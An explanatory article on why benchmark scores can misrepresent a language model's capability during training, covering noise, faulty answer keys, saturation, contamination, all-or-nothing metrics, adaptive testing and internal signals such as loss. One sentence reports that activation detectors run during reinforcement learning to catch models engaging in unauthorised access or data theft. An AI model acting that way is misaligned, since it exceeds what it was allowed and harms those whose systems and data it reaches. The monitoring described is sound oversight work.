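# Why benchmark scores can stop tracking capability during training, and what internal signals can add

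## What a benchmark score measures while a model is being trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by picking one token after another. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and during that time developers usually check what it can do by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. They plot the resulting score against training time. The score can stay flat while the model improves, or rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, so researchers have proposed measuring quantities inside the model as well.

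### Stages, checkpoints and loss

Training usually begins with pretraining. The model processes a very large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on a much smaller collection of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the final answer or runs the code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge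 and post-training (everything after pretraining) as letting the model access it.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals and can test any of them later. A curve of benchmark scores over training plots the test results from successive checkpoints.

The easiest number to follow is the loss, which pretraining reduces. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for every other token to be predicted, and averages the results. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46. A lower loss is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 4.3,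 which means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist went partway towards proposing that developers track loss instead of benchmark scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for loss as a measure that all developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 base models (models as they stand after pretraining), measured on a fixed set of the company's code that it had held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

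The same figures show that loss misses some gains in capability. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet hardly anyone would say that the models barely improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the release, attributes almost all of the progress in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured this gap in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov used each base model's loss and the model's release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At equal loss, models still gained 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines, but a gap of that size is hard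 to explain by those faults alone.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun et al., 2026) notes that, within a single run, loss tends to flatten out while performance on particular tasks keeps changing. Because loss is an average over all tokens, it also cannot show that a model is behind plan in arithmetic and ahead in programming. Developers need tests of particular skills to see such differences.

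### From answers to a score

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because a program only has to compare letters. Longer tasks need a more elaborate check. In SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, the model has to repair code in response to real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the project's own programmers fixed the bug and passed afterwards. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and is used to catch repairs that break something else. An answer counts as correct only if it passes both groups.

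Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right with one answer each. But models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same checkpoint may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. The measure called pass@1 deals with this by drawing *n* answers to each question and taking the fraction that are right:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(y_i \text{ is correct})$$

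Here $y_i$ is the *i*-th answer and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Three right answers out of eight give 0.375, an estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The benchmark score is the average of these fractions over all questions. Accuracy is the case where *n* is 1. Liu and colleagues draw eight answers per question when they test pretraining checkpoints. They report that a conventional evaluation of a model with 7 billion weights takes about an hour, which makes frequent testing slow.

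Scores are also noisier on benchmarks with fewer questions. If a model answers each question once and gets about half right, the standard error of its accuracy is a little over 2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 questions and about 6 points on one of 64. Many of the small bumps in a training curve are therefore noise.

### The score and the capability behind it

Capability, as distinct from the score, is what the model can do on new tasks of a kind. Nobody observes it directly. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the relation between the two as

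$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where *s* is the score, *q* the model's true quality, $\xi$ a systematic bias, $\epsilon$ random noise and *B* the validity of the benchmark, meaning how well its questions tell current models apart. As validity falls, the noise counts for more. The bias is the nastier term, because testing more often does nothing to shrink it.

SWE-bench is a real example of a biased benchmark. In 2024 OpenAI examined its tests and found that many rejected valid repairs, for instance because they required the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentioned. Professional programmers screened the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that they judged sound. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the screened one. Some of the rise could have come from a larger share of easy tasks in the new set, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as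 one would expect if impossible tasks had been lowering them. The software around a model matters even more. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the program that gave it the code and handled its edits.

A constant bias would matter little during training, because it would shift the score curve up or down without changing its shape. Bias becomes a problem when the gap between score and capability changes from one checkpoint to the next. This can happen in three ways, shown here with invented curves.

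**The score is flat while capability rises.** A developer tests a model every week on 500 school mathematics problems. The model scores 95% by week four and stays there until week ten, because the answer key is wrong for most of the remaining 5%. Over the same six weeks, the share of harder, newly written problems it can solve rises from 10% to 40%. The benchmark has reached saturation, meaning that the best models score near the maximum it allows and their scores can no longer be told apart statistically. Researchers have since developed a numerical saturation index. Scores can also stay flat near the bottom of the scale. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question best separates AI models when its difficulty is close to their level, so a test that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy.

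**The score rises while capability does not.** In another run, the score on a programming benchmark stays at 40% for five weeks, then rises to 60% in the sixth. That week's training data included a forum where people had posted the benchmark's tasks and their solutions. The model still solves 40% of new tasks of the same type and difficulty. This is called contamination, or leakage, and it occurs when training data contains test questions or answers, whether word for word or reworded. It can happen unintentionally. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SWE-bench, which is built from public code, was probably in the training data of large models.

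**The score jumps while capability grows smoothly.** A third model learns to do ten-step calculations, and the grader accepts only a correct final result. Over six successive checkpoints, its chance of getting a single step right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%. If one wrong step spoils the result and errors are independent, the share of calculations it gets right rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. On a plot of these scores, the model appears unable to do the task for half of its training and then suddenly appears to learn it.

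Any of these curves could also be accurate. Learning does stall, models do make real gains in a week, and an abrupt change in the score may reflect an abrupt change in the model. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell from its shape whether it is tracking capability.

### What depends on the scores

Developers use these curves during training, for example to adjust the data mix, the proportions of code, mathematics, web text and other material in the training data. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers follow scores on a range of tasks and, when one departs from expectations, change the mix to bring it back. If a score lags only because the benchmark is saturated, the extra data goes where it isn't needed. If the test has leaked into the training data, the score hides a weakness that more data might have fixed.

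Developers also use benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. Computing time is expensive, so a flat curve is a reason to end a run or move on to the next stage. Near the end of a run, they compare checkpoints and keep the one that scores best, which is a poor way to choose if the differences are noise or one checkpoint was trained on the test questions.

The highest-stakes decisions concern safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores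 set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs these scores with other evidence and can ask human experts to investigate further. If OpenAI's forecasts indicate a severe risk before release, it applies the framework to a checkpoint chosen during development. The framework treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

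In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for a model called Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. The reasons included the evidence on Astra and a separate security incident. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level, making it the first to reach that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement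 learning run.

A saturated test could have shown none of the change in Astra. A contaminated test could lead developers to stop training a harmless model, though that would be a much less serious mistake.

### Internal signals and the models that make them measurable

An internal signal is computed from the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text), weights, gradients (the directions in which training would next adjust the weights) or full output probabilities, rather than from graded answers. Loss is the oldest example. A newer one is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. Internal signals are appealing because many of them need no answer key and are not capped at 100%.

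Internal signals can have the same problems as benchmark scores. The text used to compute a loss can leak into the training data, as test questions can. Ivanov avoided this by using only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. An internal signal also doesn't necessarily track capability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

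Companies already examine their models' internals during training to catch misconduct. For example, OpenAI runs detectors on the activations of its most capable models at every token during reinforcement learning with tools, to catch behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft. This monitoring doesn't establish whether activations can also show how capable a model has become.

To study that question, researchers need a model's weights from many points in its training, and the leading companies do not publish these. Most of the evidence comes from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 as a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 public checkpoints each, all trained on the same text in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in 2024. Its training data is also public, so researchers can search for leaked test questions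 as well as examine the model. The third generation of OLMo comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues chose it because its checkpoints cover the whole course of training at close intervals, with further versions from post-training. The models in both families are small by current standards, while the largest in Ivanov's sample has a trillion weights. Pythia also never went through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it can only provide evidence about pretraining.

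## Theory: why a score can stand still, or jump, while the model improves steadily

A benchmark can be misleading even if none of its questions were in the training data. Simple arithmetic explains much of the problem and gives a rough estimate of how large each effect is.

### Sampling noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that its designers might have used. Another sample would have produced a slightly different score. If the model answers each question once and every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

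$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions. With 500 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The difference between two independent scores is noisier than either of them, because the variances add up. Its standard error is 2.5 points, so the scores must differ by about 5 points to be told apart at the 95% level. A model that gained one point a week would need five weeks to show it. For a one-point difference to count, the test would need about 12,300 questions.

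Even this is optimistic when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Successive checkpoints usually answer the same questions, however, so a developer can compare them question by question. Suppose one checkpoint solves 400 of 500 questions and a later one solves 415, including 25 that the earlier one missed, but misses 10 that the earlier one solved. If the developer treats the two scores, 80% and 83%, as independent, they are only 1.2 standard errors apart. But the checkpoints get the same result on the other 465 questions, which add nothing to the difference between the scores. If the developer subtracts the scores question by question and uses those differences to compute the standard error, it drops to 1.2 percentage points, and the gain is now 2.5 standard errors.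 Pairing helps whenever the two checkpoints tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way. With one answer per question, the paired standard error was usually close to that of a single score, which would lower the 5-point hurdle to about 3.5 points. Most of the remaining noise came from the models' random choice of tokens, and averaging over more answers reduces it. One example uses the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One run scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish the difference from noise. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

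A smooth training curve doesn't prove that a score is precise. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so if they happen to be unusually easy or hard, the whole curve shifts without fluctuating more. Fluctuations between checkpoints can also be sizeable. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights.

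### Faulty answer keys

Suppose the answer key is wrong for a share *b* of the questions, and the model can solve the same share *q* of the questions whether the key is right or wrong. Its correct answers are marked wrong where the key is wrong, so its score is about (1 − *b*)*q*. A perfect model scores about 1 − *b*. To score higher, a model has to reproduce mistakes in the key, by luck or because it has learned them, so a score above this ceiling is a warning sign.

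The ceiling also compresses the scores just below it. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that solves 97% of the questions scores about 92%, and one that solves them all scores 95%. A 500-question test can't reliably distinguish two independent scores that close.

Faulty questions are common in widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Heineman and colleagues point to 20 subjects where at least 5% of the questions contain errors. They also ranked the subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores between models divided by the variation in scores across one model's last few checkpoints. Ten of the 20 faulty subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence that a low ratio indicates faulty questions.

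### Questions that are too easy or too hard

Educational testing has a standard model of how the chance of solving a question depends on ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how steeply *p* rises with ability. The curve of *p* against θ is S-shaped and passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty.

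A question contributes more to an estimate of ability when *p* changes faster with ability and when a single answer is less noisy. The slope of the curve is *a*·*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*). The information in the question is the slope squared divided by the variance, or *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. A question that the model solves 99% or 1% of the time carries about one twenty-fifth of that maximum.

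The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so does the amount the score changes when ability changes. A smaller standard error therefore doesn't by itself mean that an easy test is better at measuring ability.

The most useful questions therefore change during training. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a run of 50 checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard. They then built a test that chooses each question based on the current estimate of the model's ability, and tried it on real pretraining runs of six models. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training time and measured ability was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for another method of choosing ten questions. Some of the flatness in ordinary curves thus comes from how developers choose and count the questions.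 But no selection method helps once a benchmark runs out of hard questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacements cost more as models improve, because fewer experts can write them.

### All-or-nothing marking

The ten-step calculations in the earlier example seemed to appear suddenly because one wrong step spoiled the result. In general, if an answer needs *k* correct tokens and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the accuracy is about *p*ᵏ. For an answer of 20 tokens:

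| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 54.4% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the score, and the slightly smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds almost 70. At 0.70, the model gets fewer than one answer in a thousand right, so a 500-question test will most likely record a score of zero. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily across this whole range.

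Some researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same arithmetic to argue that many of these jumps came from the metric. Their argument concerned models of different sizes, but it applies just as well to successive checkpoints.

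They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was steady. Testing on more problems also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. They also produced a jump in an image model by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

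### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't deny that some abilities might appear abruptly. They also conceded that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgement may itself have a threshold. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for one with four digits out of five correct, and a command with one wrong token may not run at all. In the table, a 20-token command works about one time in eight at a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and four times in five at 0.99. For the user, that is a large change in usefulness, however gradually the model improved. Accuracy on the whole command records this change correctly but is a poor way to anticipate it, as a developer watching for a dangerous capability needs to do.

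Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested checkpoints during training. MMLU scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability the models assigned to the correct option, which has no threshold, followed the same pattern.

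A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before that point. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, so lower is better. But it can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. This weakens one piece of Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

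Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. This explanation accounts for jumps between separately trained models better than for jumps within one run.

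A developer who sees accuracy jump can rescore the same checkpoints with a continuous measure. If the jump disappears, the scoring method probably caused it. If it remains, the model's behaviour may really have changed quickly, though experiments on small networks show that gradual internal progress can come before such a change.

### Measuring probabilities instead of right answers

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the developer can use the probability of the correct letter as the score instead of sampling an answer. This removes the noise from random token choice. Miller calculates that it cuts the variance of the score by two thirds in an example where the questions' difficulties are spread evenly. The method doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning first.

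For longer answers, the usual continuous measure is the loss on a reference answer, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to a solution known to be correct. Heineman and colleagues divided this loss by the length of the answer and compared it with ordinary scoring on models with a billion weights. Using the loss raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. Small models fail most of these tasks, so their accuracy has little room to vary, but the probability they assign to the reference answer still changes.

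A measurement with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates models and is repeatable, but it may still measure the wrong thing. Loss on a wrong reference answer is as misleading as a score based on a wrong answer key. Loss can also mislead when a model finds a valid solution that looks nothing like the reference.

Results on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct option doubles from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong one rises from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now gets the question wrong. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on ARC Challenge. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75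 with the computing power used in training. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total given to the available options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

### When loss falls and skill does not

Pretraining loss is less directly tied to any particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Some of those tasks did improve overall, so the 39% understates how often lower loss came with better performance.

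The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their performance on a question-answering task at a given loss. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code.

Loss can also improve while a model becomes less likely to find a right answer in several attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) traces this to loss being an average, which can improve while its tail gets worse. Suppose that at one checkpoint the probability the model gives every good answer is about 7 times too low. At a later checkpoint it is only 1.6 times too low for four fifths of the answers, but 148 times too low for the rest. The average logarithm of these ratios, which is what loss tracks, has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4. Yet with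 16 attempts per question, the later model will rarely produce any of the answers in the remaining fifth.

Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile, the share of good answers whose probability is too low by a factor of *N* or more. In this example, it rises from zero to 20% for *N* = 16. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, a measure equivalent to loss improved throughout, while coverage got worse during part of training. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best at solving problems when given many attempts. This matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward right answers that the model sometimes produces. The task was small and artificial, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in large runs.

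There is also evidence that loss can predict task performance well under the right conditions. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed alike at equal loss when they had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on later work that extends this to different architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. These findings are compatible with the irregular results on the 46 tasks, because two models with equal loss can be equally good at a task even if performance on it stays flat or declines as loss falls. But developers often change the data mix during a run, and the relation between loss and skill may no longer hold after that.

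## Surveys: how many benchmarks still separate models and checkpoints

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how well 60 text benchmarks still separate the best models. They compared the scores of the top five models on each benchmark. By their measure, 29 of the 60 showed high saturation, and 14 of those 29 showed very high saturation. They had started from 190 benchmarks that large developers used in 61 reports between 2022 and late 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had an up-to-date leaderboard, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.

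### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

*S* is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an *S* of 0.7 and very high from 0.9. The fifth model is about 0.6 standard errors behind the first at 0.7, and about a third of a standard error behind at 0.9.

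The standard error uses the usual formula for a score, but with an effective number of questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equal to the square root of the actual number. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the actual numbers, the largest benchmarks would have almost no sampling error and would look unsaturated even if their top scores were very close. Taking the square root reduces this effect, but it also makes every standard error much larger than the usual formula would give. For a test of 1,000 questions, it is 5.6 times larger.

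Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on such a test and the fifth-best scores 0.90. The effective number of questions is 31.6, so the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points. This gives an *R* of 0.28 and an *S* of 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, *R* is 1.56 and *S* is 0.09, which counts as low saturation.

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The table lists five that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. Its last two columns show the results of applying the ordinary standard error to their figures.

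| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with the real number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
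| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 do not separate their top five models on either calculation, since the gap between first and fifth is below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart. There is a case for using a larger standard error than the textbook one, because leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and settings, but the data give no particular reason to use the square root.

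When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the real number of questions, the benchmarks' ranking changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same category. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though three of the five in the table moved further. Using the real number of questions also lowers the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ at all, so the count of 29 could only shrink. The survey's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

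### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, as with LiveBench, where the top models score around 79%. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools.

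The index doesn't distinguish between these two conditions because its formula doesn't include a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues had no reliable estimates of the true ceilings and used the best observed score instead, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have plenty of room for higher scores.

Saturation can also mean that models have mastered a skill. This is probably the case when a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill and the best models cluster near its true ceiling. A developer can then test that skill less often and use the computing time elsewhere. Saturation is a problem when the models still differ in the skill but the test is too small, too easy or too narrow to show the difference.

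It can be hard to know which of these has happened. On MATH-500, the top five models in the survey scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, while the best model in the 2021 paper that introduced the problems scored 6.9%. The recent scores could reflect mastery or memorisation of some of the answers, since the survey lists contamination as a known issue with the benchmark. The test itself provides no way to tell which.

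### Do old or public tests saturate more?

The survey also looked for features that might keep a benchmark useful for longer. It found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference is not statistically significant. If the 60 benchmarks were split evenly into three age groups, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the observed difference of 12. Older tests may well saturate more, since developers have had longer to optimise for them, but this sample is too small to show it.

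The evidence on keeping test questions private is even weaker. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private questions, and concluded that keeping questions private doesn't prevent saturation. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If two of those four had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would have run from 7% to 93%. With so few private benchmarks, they could easily have missed a large protective effect. Even if privacy has no effect on saturation, it may still be worthwhile, because a private benchmark can saturate through real improvement while its questions stay out of the training data.

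In a statistical model that included many features, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with larger tests less saturated. The link with size is partly built into the index. For the same two models with the same scores of 0.92 and 0.90, the index is 0.98 on a test of 100 questions, 0.78 on 10,000 and 0.46 on 100,000. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the association goes beyond that.

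English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but mostly because they were older, by 16 months on average. Tests written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age. Multiple-choice and free-form tests saturated about equally.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, concludes that saturation weakens the case for treating small score differences as real, though it doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

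### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

The survey compares the best models of rival companies, but a developer in the middle of a training run needs to tell this week's checkpoint from last week's. A test that no longer separates the top models may still be useful for a small model, or it may even be too hard for it.

Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to measure the noise in a training curve without the compute needed to train the same model many times. They trained 20 models of a billion weights each, ten that saw the data in different orders and ten that started from different random weights, and compared the spread of their scores with the fluctuation over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure were usually noisy by the other, with an R² of 0.86 for data order and 0.82 for starting weights. Developers can therefore estimate noise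 from checkpoints they already have. Heineman and colleagues define it as the standard deviation of the last *n* scores divided by their mean.

In their ARC Challenge example, scores ranged over 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores scattered normally around a constant level, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Two single checkpoints would then have to differ by about 1.2 points for a developer to rule out noise at the 95% level. Averaging five checkpoints on each side would lower this threshold to about 0.5 points if their fluctuations were independent, but it would add a delay because the average reflects older checkpoints too.

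Developers often use small models to choose training data for larger ones, and Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging improves that choice. They had trained small and larger models on 25 data collections, and measured how often the better of two small models shared its training data with the better of the two larger ones. Using the average score on 30 tasks, the small models were right 68.9% of the time with single final checkpoints and 71.3% with averaged ones. Averaging also made it easier to predict, partway through training, which of two models would finish ahead.

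The choice of benchmark mattered more. A benchmark's reliability for these decisions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of the spread of scores between models to the noise. Neither a wide spread nor low noise was enough on its own. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better data collection only 46% of the time when a program marked their answers right or wrong, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 77% when Heineman and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers instead.

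They also found that a smaller test can be better. Together, the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios had a higher ratio than all 57 subjects and led to the right decision 2.6 percentage points more often. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, among other remedies, but extra questions help only if they separate models.

Heineman and colleagues measured how well a benchmark separates models trained on different data, which limits how far their results apply to tracking a run. A benchmark could separate those models well and still stay flat during the last third of a single run.

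### Choosing questions to suit the model

Hofmann and colleagues built an adaptive test that deals with that last third more directly. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the results of 102 existing models. Each new checkpoint starts with the same question. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier one. The test produces an estimate of ability rather than a percentage, so the score takes into account the difficulty of the questions solved.

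The jumpiness of a training curve is the total size of its moves up and down between successive checkpoints, divided by its overall change. A steady climb scores about 1. With 100 questions per benchmark, the curves averaged 19.8 for ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen questions and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Converting answers to the random questions into ability estimates lowered the figure only to 17.8, so most of the improvement came from the choice of questions.

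The clearest case is the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. During the last 30% of its training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen questions from the same benchmark kept rising until the end. A developer who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the model had stopped improving at this kind of task. Over the whole run, the rank correlation with training time was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for estimated ability.

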